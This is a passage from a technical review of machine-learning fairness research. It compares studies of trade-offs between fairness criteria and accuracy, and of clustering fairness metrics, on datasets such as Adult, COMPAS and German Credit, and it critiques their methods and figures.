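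### The best possible classifier for each dataset

Lazri, Dervovic and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Fairness and Accuracy in Data-Restricted Binary Classification*, compared pairs of criteria directly. They replaced the trained model with the most accurate classifier that could exist for a dataset under given fairness conditions. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a generator, a neural network that produces artificial records resembling the real ones, and use it to create one million records.
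2. Divide these records into 256 cells of similar people, and count the members of each group and the positive outcomes in each cell.
3. Describe a classifier as a list of 256 probabilities, each of which is the chance that a person in that cell receives a positive prediction. If the classifier may use group membership, each group has its own list.
4. Find the list with the highest accuracy that keeps the chosen fairness gaps within a tolerance.

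The accuracy and the fairness gaps are weighted sums of these probabilities, so step 4 is a linear programme, which a computer can solve exactly. Predictive parity, which is not among the criteria, doesn't fit this form because its denominator, the number of positive predictions, changes with the classifier.

Repeating step 4 at different tolerances produces a Pareto front, here a set of classifiers whose accuracy can improve only if the tolerance is loosened. Most criteria reduced accuracy only slightly on their own, even when they had to hold exactly. Pairs of criteria reduced it more, and the pair that reduced it most depended on the dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the best classifier that may use group membership, averaged over tolerances from 0 to 0.2. Equal accuracy means that predictions are correct equally often in both groups.

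| Dataset and groups | Statistical parity and equalized odds | Statistical parity and equal accuracy | Equal accuracy and equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 79.8% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| Law School (race) | 91.0% | 89.1% | 87.6% |
| Dutch census (sex) | 76.6% | 82.1% | 82.6% |

Lazri and colleagues conclude that equal accuracy conflicts with the other criteria on Adult and Law School, and that statistical parity does so on the Dutch census. The averages support the narrower claim that combining statistical parity with equalized odds lowers accuracy the least of any pair on Adult and Law School, and the most on the Dutch census. But on the Dutch census, statistical parity with equal accuracy lowers accuracy only slightly more than the best pair does, and on Adult the accuracy losses of the three pairs differ by only 1.3 points.

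The base-rate algebra explains much of this reversal. When base rates are unequal, statistical parity and equalized odds can both hold exactly only if TPR = FPR. A classifier can then be no more accurate than one that predicts the more common outcome for everyone. From the counts given earlier, that accuracy is 75% on Adult, 89% on Law School and only 52% on the Dutch census. Consistent with this, accuracy under the two criteria varied far more with the tolerance on the Dutch census (a standard deviation of 9.3 points) than on Adult (0.8) or Law School (1.0).

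Equal accuracy rules out giving everyone the same prediction. Predicting a low income for everyone in Adult is correct for 89% of women but only 69% of men. The small loss of accuracy from combining statistical parity with equalized odds on Adult and Law School therefore doesn't mean that the two criteria agree there. If Lazri and colleagues had used balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, a model that satisfied both criteria exactly would have scored 50% on all three datasets.

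Even so, these fronts are stronger evidence of dependence on the data than correlations among trained models, which also depend on the algorithm. The linear programme searches every classifier that the cells allow, using the same procedure for each dataset, so a change in the ranking of pairs must come from the estimated distributions. A negative correlation between two metrics can reflect poor training rather than a real conflict, because the algorithm may have failed to find models that do well on both. But if the best possible classifier loses accuracy under two criteria, no algorithm can avoid that loss with the same information.

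The weak point is the estimate of the distribution. By the researchers' error bound, the real records support only 48 cells for Adult, 20 for Law School and 59 for the Dutch census. They checked the generator at that resolution and found correlations of 0.88 to 0.98 between the real and artificial distributions. Generating a million records reduces random noise in the cells, but it cannot add information about law students that the original 20,798 records lacked. The reversal doesn't depend on the finer division, though. The pair of statistical parity and equalized odds was the least restrictive on Adult and Law School and the most restrictive on the Dutch census at all six resolutions, from 16 cells to 512, whether or not the classifier could use group membership.

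The effect of withholding group membership from the classifier also varied by dataset. Without it, exactly meeting equal accuracy and equal false positive rates lowered accuracy by another 3 points on Adult and another 10 on Law School.

Some of the classifiers on these fronts would be hard to defend in practice. To satisfy equal accuracy, the linear programme sometimes gave very different scores to neighbouring cells, which contain similar people. Lazri and colleagues then limited such differences, which is a form of individual fairness. Combining this limit with any three of the group criteria reduced accuracy to about 50%.

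### Accuracy-fairness curves for individual datasets

*Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (Taufiq, Ton and Liu, 2024) estimates the trade-off between accuracy and a single fairness criterion on each dataset. The trade-off curve shows, for every level of accuracy, the smallest fairness gap that a model of a given type can achieve while being at least that accurate.

Taufiq and colleagues motivate their approach with two imaginary crime datasets. In dataset A, crime rates are the same in all racial groups. In dataset B, historical factors have produced a disproportionate crime rate in one group. A model that treats the groups alike would lose more accuracy on B. The researchers therefore consider it impractical to require both a certain accuracy and a fairness gap below 10% on both datasets. They recommend setting the fairness requirement from each dataset's accuracy-fairness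 curve.

Researchers usually estimate such a curve by training many models to minimise prediction error plus a penalty for unfairness, with a different weight on the penalty for each model. Taufiq and colleagues instead train one neural network that takes this weight as an additional input. They draw the weight at random during training, so that afterwards a user can enter any weight in the range and obtain the corresponding classifier. Their method took about a fortieth of the computing time of the comparison methods, which trained 40 models each.

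A curve from a limited test set contains sampling error. When the researchers evaluated the same COMPAS model on two random test sets, one curve looked worse than the other at accuracies between 62% and 66%. They therefore set aside data to calculate confidence limits for the best achievable curve.

The upper limit is valid even if the network is badly trained. Suppose the data show, with high confidence, that a classifier is at least 64% accurate and has a gap of at most 0.12. The smallest achievable gap at 64% accuracy is then at most 0.12, because this classifier already achieves it. The lower limit is harder to establish because a better model might exist. Taufiq and colleagues train two additional models in the ordinary way and, if either outperforms the network, lower the limit to allow for the difference, but this adjustment is only an estimate. They prove that, under certain assumptions,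 the network's shortfall becomes negligible with enough training data. In their tests, no more than 3% of any competing method's results fell below the lower limit.

The limits can be wide. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the formulas used to calculate them, gives a margin of √(ln(2/α)/2n) for accuracy, where n is the number of people in the set-aside data and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, the margin is 5.5 percentage points for a tenth of the COMPAS records (about 617 people) and 2.0 points for a tenth of Adult. Small differences between two datasets' curves are therefore weak evidence that the datasets really differ.

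Some of the differences they found were larger than that. A gap near zero was much easier to reach on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, than on COMPAS. The statistical parity gap rose gradually with accuracy on Adult and COMPAS, but on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it rose sharply once accuracy passed 90%. Photographs and tables require different networks, so comparing Adult with COMPAS, which are both tables, better isolates the effect of the data.

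The study also shows how much the algorithm can matter when the data stay the same. Across all the datasets and metrics, 45% of the results from adversarial training, a common method for reducing bias, were worse than the upper limit. The figure was 3% for a method that uses kernel density estimation. A researcher who relied on a weak algorithm could mistake its failures for a trade-off caused by the data.

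The argument against a single tolerance is weaker than the evidence for the curves. It rules out fixing both the tolerance and the accuracy for all datasets, but a regulator could still set one tolerance everywhere and accept lower accuracy on dataset B. A curve shows how much accuracy would be lost by narrowing the gap, but not how large a gap is acceptable. If developers set each tolerance according to how much accuracy they would lose, they would allow the largest gaps where historical disadvantage had made equality hardest to achieve without losing accuracy.

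### Why the cost of fairness varies

Unequal base rates explain why statistical parity reduces accuracy, but not why equal opportunity does, because a perfectly accurate model satisfies equal opportunity. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the loss under equal opportunity to features that predict the outcome better in one group than in the other. Their analysis assumes unlimited data and a base rate of one half in both groups, so neither sampling error nor unequal base rates can cause this loss.

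The example uses normally distributed exam scores with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, people with a negative outcome average 0 and those with a positive outcome average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. The most accurate cutoff is midway between the two averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group.

| Group | Cutoff | Positives missed | Negatives wrongly selected | Overall error |
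|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 2 (most accurate) | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Disadvantaged | 2.5 (most accurate) | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Disadvantaged | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Advantaged | 2.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |

The most accurate cutoffs fail equal opportunity because they miss 6.7% of positives in the disadvantaged group and 2.3% in the advantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cutoff to 2 fixes this but raises that group's overall error to 9.1%. Raising the advantaged group's cutoff to 2.5 also works, but it raises that group's error to 3.7%.

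To state this generally, Dutta and colleagues measure how well the features separate positives from negatives in a group. They use a quantity called Chernoff information:

C = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the features among negatives and positives, the sum runs over all feature values x, and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. C is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the example, it is 2 for the advantaged group and 1.125 for the disadvantaged group. Dutta and colleagues use C to approximate the lowest achievable error. They prove that, within this approximation, the most accurate classifiers also satisfy equal opportunity if C is the same in both groups. If C differs, the most accurate classifiers fail equal opportunity, and changing them to satisfy it makes predictions less accurate for at least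 one group.

Two datasets with identical base rates and group sizes can therefore have different accuracy-fairness curves. The curve can also change for the same people if someone records more about them. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature increases C exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In their example, adding a second score for the disadvantaged group, which averages 1 for negatives and 2 for positives, lowers that group's overall error under equal opportunity from 9.1% to 7.3%.

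They also dispute that accuracy should be measured against the recorded data. They prove that when the features separate positive from negative outcomes less well in one group, there is always an alternative, "ideal" distribution for that group on which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. In the example, if people in the disadvantaged group with a negative outcome averaged 0 instead of 1, a cutoff of 2 would be the most accurate for both groups, and requiring equal opportunity would not reduce accuracy.

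The theorem proves that such a distribution exists mathematically, but not that the recorded scores are biased. Several distributions may meet its conditions, and choosing among them requires information about how the bias arose, which the dataset doesn't contain. A lender would still lose money on borrowers who default, whatever the ideal distribution looks like.

### The same network on four datasets

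Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, trained the same small neural network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and MEPS (a US survey of medical care). They increased the weight on fairness in steps. Their eight metrics, which they designed so that stakeholders could weight them, are all ratios between groups, with 1 as parity. Some compare group averages, and others compare matched individuals. Each metric has one version that uses everyone's predictions and another that uses only people whose true outcome is positive.

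Increasing fairness generally reduced accuracy on all four datasets, but by different amounts. Rahman and colleagues found that the loss depended on how far the ordinary model was from parity. For the metrics that use everyone's predictions, the ordinary model's values were 0.46 to 0.49 on Adult, 0.50 to 0.56 on MEPS, 0.55 to 0.64 on COMPAS and 0.57 to 0.71 on German Credit. On MEPS, a small weight on fairness slightly improved accuracy. The German Credit curves were erratic, which the researchers attribute to the dataset having only 1,000 records.

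They also shifted weight between two fairness metrics while keeping the total weight on fairness constant. One metric compared matched individuals with positive outcomes, and the other compared average predictions for groups. The table shows the result of moving from 90% of the weight on the individual metric to 90% on the group metric.

| Dataset | Individual metric | Group metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
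| MEPS | 0.87 to 0.72 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 84.7% to 85.4% |
| COMPAS | 0.76 to 0.68 | 0.89 to 0.94 | 92.6% to 96.3% |

The two metrics conflict on both datasets, so their relationship differs in strength but not in direction. However, in a few cases, including on COMPAS, moving the last part of the weight to the group metric made both metrics worse. Rahman and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

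The COMPAS results should be treated with caution because the ordinary model's accuracy was 96.6%, whereas the COMPAS curves that Taufiq and colleagues compared were at accuracies in the low to mid 60s. A gap this large suggests that the network's inputs may have included information recorded after the defendants were released, such as details of a new arrest. If so, the COMPAS figures do not describe the trade-off that a court would face, because a court has to make its predictions without that information.

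### When estimates of one metric disagree

Some apparent conflicts come from the way researchers estimate a metric. This happens in regression, where a model predicts a number, such as an insurance cost, instead of a class. The regression counterpart of statistical parity is independence, which holds when predictions have the same distribution in both groups. To measure it, some researchers estimate the ratio of the two groups' distributions at each predicted value. They commonly train a second model to predict a person's group from the first model's prediction, then convert its probabilities into ratios.

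Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, tested whether the choice of this second model matters. They trained 22 prediction models on each of three datasets, covering law students' grades, crime in US communities and insurance costs. They measured the fairness of the same predictions with different estimators and calculated Spearman correlations between the results. Interchangeable estimators would rank the 22 models in the same order, giving a correlation of 1.

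| Estimators of independence | Law students | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge and polynomial kernel | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian kernel and polynomial kernel | 0.10 | −0.58 | −0.67 |

Logistic regression and ridge are closely related linear methods, so their agreement is unsurprising. The kernel methods can fit curved relationships, and on two of the datasets they tended to rank the prediction models in opposite orders.

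Almajed and colleagues then created 40 artificial datasets in which the two groups' distributions differed by varying amounts. The estimators disagreed more as the distributions moved apart. When the distributions overlap little, the second model can predict a person's group almost with certainty, and tiny differences in its predicted probability greatly change the resulting ratio. With groups of equal size, a probability of 0.999 gives a ratio of 999, while 0.9999 gives 9,999. Almajed and colleagues identify probabilities this high as one likely cause of the disagreement and suspect there are others.

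A correlation of −0.67 between two estimates of independence cannot reflect a conflict between values, because both estimate the same metric from the same predictions. But if a researcher used one estimator for independence and the other for a different criterion, the disagreement between the estimators could look like a conflict between the criteria that occurs only on datasets with little overlap. Group metrics for yes-or-no classifiers avoid this problem because researchers can calculate them directly from counts.

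## Studies that pool datasets to find one small set of metrics

A short fixed list of metrics would be enough in practice if most metrics were near-duplicates. Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough*, make the most detailed case that they are. In a review of 60 recent papers, they found only 13 that used more than five fairness metrics, although IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit offers 45. They wanted to know whether a few metrics could replace the rest.

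### Seven clusters from seven datasets

The researchers computed 26 metrics on seven datasets. Four were Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. The others were smaller: 297 heart patients, 1,044 students and 891 passengers on the Titanic. On each dataset they trained a plain logistic regression and two models designed to be fairer. One used reweighing, which changes how much each training example counts, and the other used the Meta Fair Classifier, which penalises unfairness during training. They divided each dataset into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated this 20 times with new random divisions, so each method produced 100 values of every metric on every dataset. (The preprint, *Fair Enough* (2021), used 25 repeats.)

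They then grouped the metrics by hierarchical clustering:

1. Calculate the Spearman correlation between every pair of metrics, which gives a single table of 26 rows and 26 columns.
2. Convert each correlation into a distance, 1 − |correlation|, so that a correlation of 0.9 or −0.9 becomes a distance of 0.1.
3. Join the two closest metrics into a group, then the next closest pair of metrics or groups, and so on until everything is in one group.
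4. Undo every join made at a distance above 0.57. Any cutoff between 0.49 and 0.64 would have left the same clusters.

The metrics fell into seven clusters. In the table below, the false omission rate is the share of negative predictions that are wrong, and the false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong. The last column lists the datasets that were unfair by most metrics in the cluster. Difference metrics counted as fair between −0.1 and 0.1, and ratio metrics between 0.8 and 1.2.

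| Metrics in the cluster | Number | Mostly "unfair" on |
|---|---|---|
| Differences and ratios in false omission rate and overall error rate | 4 | Adult, Heart (tied on Titanic) |
| Average absolute odds difference, and a measure of how much the model amplifies bias in the data | 2 | All except Student |
| Theil index and two related inequality indices | 3 | All |
| Difference and ratio in false discovery rate | 2 | Titanic (tied on Student) |
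| Differences and ratios in selection rate, false positive rate and false negative rate; true positive rate difference; average odds difference | 8 | All except Student |
| Inequality indices computed between groups | 6 | None |
| Overall selection rate | 1 | All |

Majumder and colleagues advise developers to decide which type of fairness they want, find the matching clusters, and test one metric from each. They expect that metric to show when bias rises or falls on the other metrics in its cluster. They also clustered four metrics that describe a dataset before any training. Two of these, the difference and the ratio of the groups' base rates, fell in the same cluster.

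Clustering shortens the list of metrics considerably, and some of the clusters do not follow from the metrics' definitions. For example, the difference in selection rates fell in the same cluster as the differences in true and false positive rates, even though the algebra relating them through base rates allows them to diverge.

Metrics within a cluster may be only moderately correlated. The article describes the distance between two groups as the average over their pairs of metrics, though it also names Ward's method, which is a different rule. If the distances are averages, the stable range from 0.49 to 0.64 means that every join inside a cluster had an average absolute correlation of at least 0.51, while the next join would have had about 0.36. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks, so one metric could easily change without a matching change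 in another.

### Agreement on what counts as fair

The share of the 26 metrics that classed a dataset as unfair ranged from 27% on Student to 73% on Titanic. (The preprint gave 23% and 77%, and one passage of the journal article still uses those figures.) Two developers who picked different metrics at random would therefore often reach different conclusions about the same dataset.

Majumder and colleagues found much more agreement within the clusters. The four metrics in the cluster of false omission and error rates all agreed on five datasets. Agreement fell to 75% on Student and 50% on Titanic, where the two false omission metrics indicated unfairness and the two error-rate metrics did not. So even by the researchers' own test, one metric could not represent the whole cluster on every dataset.

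Two of the published verdicts also look wrong. On German Credit, the article lists the true positive rate difference as fair and the false negative rate difference as unfair, which is impossible because the two are always the same size. On COMPAS, it lists the ratio of false omission rates as fair but reports a median of 0.617 for plain logistic regression, well outside the fair range. With that verdict corrected, agreement in the first cluster on COMPAS would also be 75%.

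Verdicts are a poor test of the clusters because they depend on the thresholds. Two of the inequality indices, the coefficient of variation and the generalized entropy index, always rank models identically because the first is defined as twice the square root of the second. Yet they gave opposite verdicts on four datasets, since an entropy index of 0.09 passes the 0.1 threshold while the corresponding coefficient of variation, 0.6, fails it.

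Agreement among metrics can be just as uninformative. The six between-group indices classed almost everything as fair, and Majumder and colleagues found them insensitive to changes in the model. They recommend dropping clusters of this kind. The overall selection rate does not compare groups, so a model counts as unfair under it whenever more than 10% of people get positive predictions. The cluster containing the average absolute odds difference has the same majority verdict as the eight-metric cluster on all seven datasets, although the correlations separate the two.

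### What pooling can hide

A single correlation table for seven datasets combines two kinds of variation. Metric values vary between models on the same dataset, and this variation matters to a developer choosing a model. They also vary between datasets because some datasets have larger disparities.

Suppose three models on one dataset score 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 on one fairness objective and 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 on a second. On another dataset with larger disparities, three models score 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 on the first objective and 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52 on the second. The objectives conflict completely within each dataset, with a correlation of −1. But if a researcher pools all six models, the Spearman correlation is +0.54, because both objectives are low on the first dataset and high on the second. The distance is then 0.46, so the two objectives would fall in the same cluster at a cutoff of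 0.57.

The gap between Student and Titanic in the share of "unfair" verdicts suggests that the datasets also differed widely in the real study. One passage of the article implies that the researchers calculated correlations within each dataset before combining them. Averaging those correlations would avoid this error, but it could still hide a dataset on which the relationship was weak or reversed.

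The models also varied little, since all the results on a dataset came from three training methods, and the 100 values for each method differed only because the records were divided differently. Correlations across these runs therefore partly reflect which people happened to be in the test set. On German Credit, for example, the median difference in false omission rates was 0 for logistic regression, but the middle half of the runs spanned 0.49. After reweighing, the median was −0.50 and the middle half spanned 0.68.

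The preprint of *Fair Enough* cautions that new data, other models, a different distance measure or a different cutoff could change the clusters. The journal article likewise limits the results to one domain, though it recommends the method for others, so neither version presents the seven metrics as a universal set.

### When opposite movements count as similarity

Step 2 of the method ignores the sign of a correlation. This is useful for the differences in true positive and false negative rates, which are equal in size but opposite in sign. A distance based on the signed correlation would put these two redundant metrics as far apart as possible.

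The same rule can also group metrics that conflict. Each pair in this table has a distance of zero:

| First metric | Second metric | Correlation | Effect of bringing the first metric to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate difference, −0.30 to 0 | False negative rate difference, 0.30 to 0 | −1 | The second also reaches zero |
| An index that cannot be negative, 0.30 to 0 | Another such index, 0 to 0.30 | −1 | The second gets worse |
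| True positive rate difference, −0.30 to 0 | Selection rate difference, 0 to 0.18 | +1 | The second gets worse |

The last row is the earlier invented example with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, in which a developer raises one group's true positive rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The signed differences in true positive rate and selection rate both rise, so their correlation is +1, but one moves towards zero and the other away from it. With base rates of 0.51 and 0.49, the signed correlation is again +1, but both absolute gaps shrink. Clusters built from signed metrics can therefore look the same on two datasets even when the corresponding objectives agree on one and conflict on the other. Majumder and colleagues put both differences in their eight-metric cluster, so a developer following their advice could test only one of them.

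In their results, the average odds difference and the average absolute odds difference fell into different clusters, even though both average the same two gaps, in true and false positive rates, and differ only in that the second takes absolute values first. The choice of datasets probably contributed. The researchers treated women as the unprivileged group on both Adult and Titanic, but women were much more likely than men to survive the sinking. As a model becomes fairer, the signed average would tend to rise towards zero on Adult and fall towards zero on Titanic, while the absolute average falls on both.

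A developer who only wants to detect bias can use signed metrics by comparing each value with its ideal. Signed metrics are harder to use in training, because an algorithm that minimises one metric from a cluster may push another past zero. Researchers have since used these clusters to choose fixed training objectives, but the clustering would need to be repeated on the objectives themselves for that purpose.

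### A smaller set, and a warning about data splits

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018), an earlier benchmark, arrived at an even shorter list of metrics. It compared four fairness-aware algorithms and several ordinary classifiers on five datasets: Adult, German Credit, two versions of the COMPAS data (one for any rearrest and one for violent crime), and the exam results of 118 firefighters seeking promotion.

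Friedler and colleagues found two main sets of correlated measures. One set compares selection rates, as a ratio or a difference. The other is based on accuracy within each group, such as true positive and true negative rates. They concluded that error rates for each class, together with one measure of selection rates, make "a good minimal working set". They also asked researchers to introduce new measures only if they behave differently from existing ones.

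This set conflicts with the seven clusters because Friedler and colleagues keep selection rates separate from error rates, while Majumder and colleagues put them in one cluster. A developer who followed Majumder and colleagues could therefore drop statistical parity or equal opportunity, though Friedler and colleagues would keep both. The base-rate algebra is a reason to keep both.

Friedler and colleagues showed correlations for two combinations of dataset and algorithm, without pooling datasets. Each combination was run on ten random splits of the data with different settings. Two combinations are too few to establish that the measures fall into the same groups on all five datasets. Some of the correlations may also result from how the measures were built. One option in the benchmark averages a rate across demographic groups instead of comparing them, and an average true positive rate reflects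 how accurate a model is rather than how equally it treats people.

The same ambiguity affects a trade-off they report on the Adult dataset between the true positive rate and the false omission rate. If the plotted values are rates rather than comparisons between groups, a negative relationship is not a conflict. A model that misses fewer positives improves on both measures, since its true positive rate is higher and, other things equal, its false omission rate is lower.

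Friedler and colleagues' more secure finding is that each algorithm's measured fairness changed considerably when only the random split into training and test data changed. On Adult, one algorithm offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness between the sexes, but its ratio of selection rates varied so much between splits that they hesitated to prefer it. A representative subset of metrics chosen using one split could therefore change with another, even if the population stayed the same. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results over a moderate number of random splits.

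### Testing whether the clusters transfer

Miron, Tolan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing multiple metrics of group fairness in data-driven decision making*, compared correlation patterns across datasets, which the other two studies did not do. They used COMPAS, German Credit, records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, and YouthCAT, a dataset of 4,753 young offenders in Catalonia. For each choice of groups, they trained seven ordinary types of classifier and computed 13 metrics for every group, including accuracy, error rates and selection rates. They then correlated these group values directly, rather than the gaps between groups.

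The metrics formed two or three clusters on each dataset. On COMPAS by race, one cluster held measures of correct prediction and the other held error and selection rates. Part of this division follows from definitions, because Miron and colleagues used signed correlations, which put metrics that always add up to one, such as the true positive rate and the false negative rate, far apart. The 13 metrics contain four such pairs, and each pair was split between the two clusters.

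This is a problem for their suggestion to choose the metric with the highest variance from each cluster. On COMPAS by race, those metrics are the true positive rate and the false negative rate. A developer who chose them would measure the same disparity twice and leave out selection rates, which had the next highest variance. The researchers do point out that equalising one of the two rates also equalises the other.

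They also used principal component analysis, which replaces a set of metrics with a smaller number of weighted combinations, called components. Averaged over datasets and repetitions, the first component explained 69% of the variance and the second 26%. This supports the idea that fairness results have a simple structure, but some of the 13 metrics are redundant. In four complementary pairs, one metric determines the other, and balanced accuracy is the average of two other metrics. Two components are also not equivalent to two metrics, because each component mixes all the metrics and its weights can change with the data. Miron and colleagues acknowledge that the components have no specific meaning.

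To test whether the relationships among the 13 metrics transfer, they listed the correlations among the metrics for each dataset and choice of groups, then calculated the correlation between each pair of lists. A value of 1 would mean that the metrics were related in the same way in both cases.

| First case | Second case | Similarity of the patterns |
|---|---|---|
| YouthCAT by sex | COMPAS by sex | 0.91 |
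| YouthCAT by sex | YouthCAT by foreign status | 0.84 |
| German Credit by sex and marital status | German Credit by foreign-worker status | 0.36 |
| COMPAS by sex | Taiwanese credit by sex | 0.34 |
| COMPAS by sex | COMPAS by race | 0.30 |
| COMPAS by sex | German Credit by foreign-worker status | 0.07 |

The average over all 28 pairs of cases was 0.40. Only five pairs exceeded 0.6, and all five came from YouthCAT and COMPAS by sex. The metric relationships on COMPAS by sex resembled those for young offenders in Catalonia far more than those on COMPAS by race. A set of metrics chosen for one protected attribute may therefore not suit another attribute in the same records.

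Miron and colleagues conclude that the clusters "do not generalize over the analyzed datasets", although they describe similar clusters across datasets at one point. Their figures support the conclusion. Miron and colleagues suggest that German Credit differs because its positive class is a good outcome, whereas a positive prediction in the other datasets leads to a penalty. Switching the positive class changes the meaning of every rate, but it cannot fully explain why the clusters differ. The Taiwanese data also have an undesirable positive class, and their pattern had a similarity of at most 0.34 to any pattern in YouthCAT or COMPAS.

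The comparison covers only four datasets and only ordinary classifiers. Low similarity between two datasets' lists of correlations also does not rule out a small set of metrics that works for both. Miron and colleagues did not choose a subset on one dataset and then test how well it represented the remaining metrics on another.

### Why some metrics improve together

The closest recent replication is *Software Fairness Dilemma*, which found positive correlations among three metrics: the selection rate gap, the true positive rate gap and the average odds difference. It improves on *Fair Enough* in two ways. It uses the metrics' absolute values, so a positive correlation means that they tend to shrink together. It also correlates the changes that each bias-reducing method produced, which removes differences in how unfair the original models were on each task.

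The study also found that the privileged group's selection rate fell significantly in 133 of the 256 combinations of method and task, its true positive rate in 130 and its false positive rate in 117. In the unprivileged group, the same rates rose significantly in 164, 142 and 156 combinations. The methods mostly shifted positive predictions from the privileged group to the unprivileged group. When all three rates start higher in the privileged group, this shift narrows all three gaps at once, which helps to explain the correlation.

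The agreement therefore depends on the starting point as well as the methods. If base rates differ and true positive rates are already equal, the same shift can narrow the gap in selection rates but open one in true positive rates.

None of the three metrics depends on the share of positive or negative predictions that are correct, so this replication cannot test the clusters for false omission and false discovery rates. Those clusters may be harder for a fixed set to represent. *FairGridSearch* (2024) calculated correlations separately for each dataset and found that a metric called FORD was negatively correlated with the other fairness metrics on Adult and COMPAS.

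## Studies that measure correlations separately for each dataset

Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021) estimate the correlations between fairness metrics separately for each combination of dataset and model type, then use them to choose a representative subset of the metrics. They want a small subset because the running time of some algorithms that reduce several kinds of unfairness at once grows exponentially with the number of constraints. A domain expert can remove irrelevant metrics but may not know how the remaining ones interact. Their method chooses the subset once, before a developer trains the final model, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method updates its selection during training.

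### Generating the models

Estimating a correlation requires many models that differ in how unfair they are. Anahideh and colleagues produce them by changing the make-up of the training data:

1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Divide the training set into four cells, one for each combination of group and true outcome.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each cell, then divide each number by their sum to get four weights that add up to 1.
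4. Build a training sample of a fixed size by drawing records with replacement, so that each cell supplies a share equal to its weight.
5. Train a model on the sample. Measure its accuracy and 16 fairness metrics on the test set, and discard it if its accuracy is below 0.5.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 1,000 models, then calculate the Pearson correlation between each pair of metrics. (Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of values follow a straight line.)
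7. Repeat everything for 30 rounds, with a new split each time, and average the correlations.

Suppose the four random numbers for Adult are 0.2 for women with low incomes, 0.6 for women with high incomes, 0.8 for men with low incomes and 0.4 for men with high incomes. The weights are then 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. In a sample of 1,000 records, 300 of the 400 women have high incomes, compared with 200 of the 600 men. A model trained on this sample would tend to favour women, although in the real data men are almost three times as likely to have a high income. Other weights produce models that favour men.

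This is a quick way to get variety, and the whole procedure took less than an hour on COMPAS. But the models are unusual because each cell supplies a quarter of the training sample on average, whereas high-earning women make up only about 4% of Adult. The typical model is therefore trained on data in which half the people have high incomes and income is unrelated to sex, then tested on data in which neither is true.

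### Choosing the representatives

Next, the algorithm groups the metrics. It picks one at random as a pivot and clusters it with every metric whose correlation with the pivot is at least a threshold, τ. It then removes that cluster and repeats the process until no metrics are left. The pivots form the representative subset. Because the result depends on the order of the pivots, the algorithm runs several times and keeps the smallest subset. Unlike the clustering in *Fair Enough*, it uses the sign of the correlation, so a metric that moves in the opposite direction from a pivot never joins its cluster.

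The table gives invented correlations among four fairness objectives on two datasets: the absolute gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and PPV.

| Pair of gaps | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate and TPR | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Selection rate and FPR | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Selection rate and PPV | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| TPR and FPR | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| TPR and PPV | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| FPR and PPV | 0.2 | 0.1 |

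With τ set to 0.5 on dataset A, a run that starts with the selection rate gap groups it with the TPR and FPR gaps and leaves the PPV gap on its own, which gives two representatives. A run that starts with the TPR gap groups it with only the selection rate gap and ends with three representatives. The algorithm keeps the first result, so the subset consists of the selection rate and PPV gaps.

On dataset B, those two metrics belong to the same cluster, and neither represents the TPR gap or the FPR gap. A developer who reused the subset from dataset A would miss both gaps, and reducing the selection rate gap might widen the TPR gap. Dataset B needs one metric from each of two clusters, such as TPR and selection rate. A fixed subset of selection rate, TPR and PPV would work on both datasets, but it has one more metric than either dataset needs.

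Anahideh and colleagues also let users choose the number of representatives instead of a threshold. The software then searches for a suitable τ, using a lemma that a higher τ never gives fewer representatives. The proof considers one pair of metrics at a time, and the lemma can fail for whole clusters. Suppose metrics A and B have a correlation of 0.6. A also has a correlation of 0.8 with each of two other metrics, and B has the same correlation with each of two more. All other correlations are below 0.5. At τ = 0.5, starting with A puts B in A's cluster and leaves B's two partners in separate clusters, for a total of three. No other order gives fewer. At τ = 0.7, A and B are in different clusters, and two clusters are enough.

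A subset chosen this way can be no better than the original list. According to *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024), the method risks circular reasoning because two correlated metrics could be equally inappropriate for the decision at hand.

### Results for four datasets and five types of model

The researchers compared Black and white defendants in COMPAS, women and men in Adult, and clients of different ages in Bank Marketing. In German Credit, they compared groups by both sex and age. They trained logistic regressions, random forests, k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, linear support vector machines and neural networks with one hidden layer.

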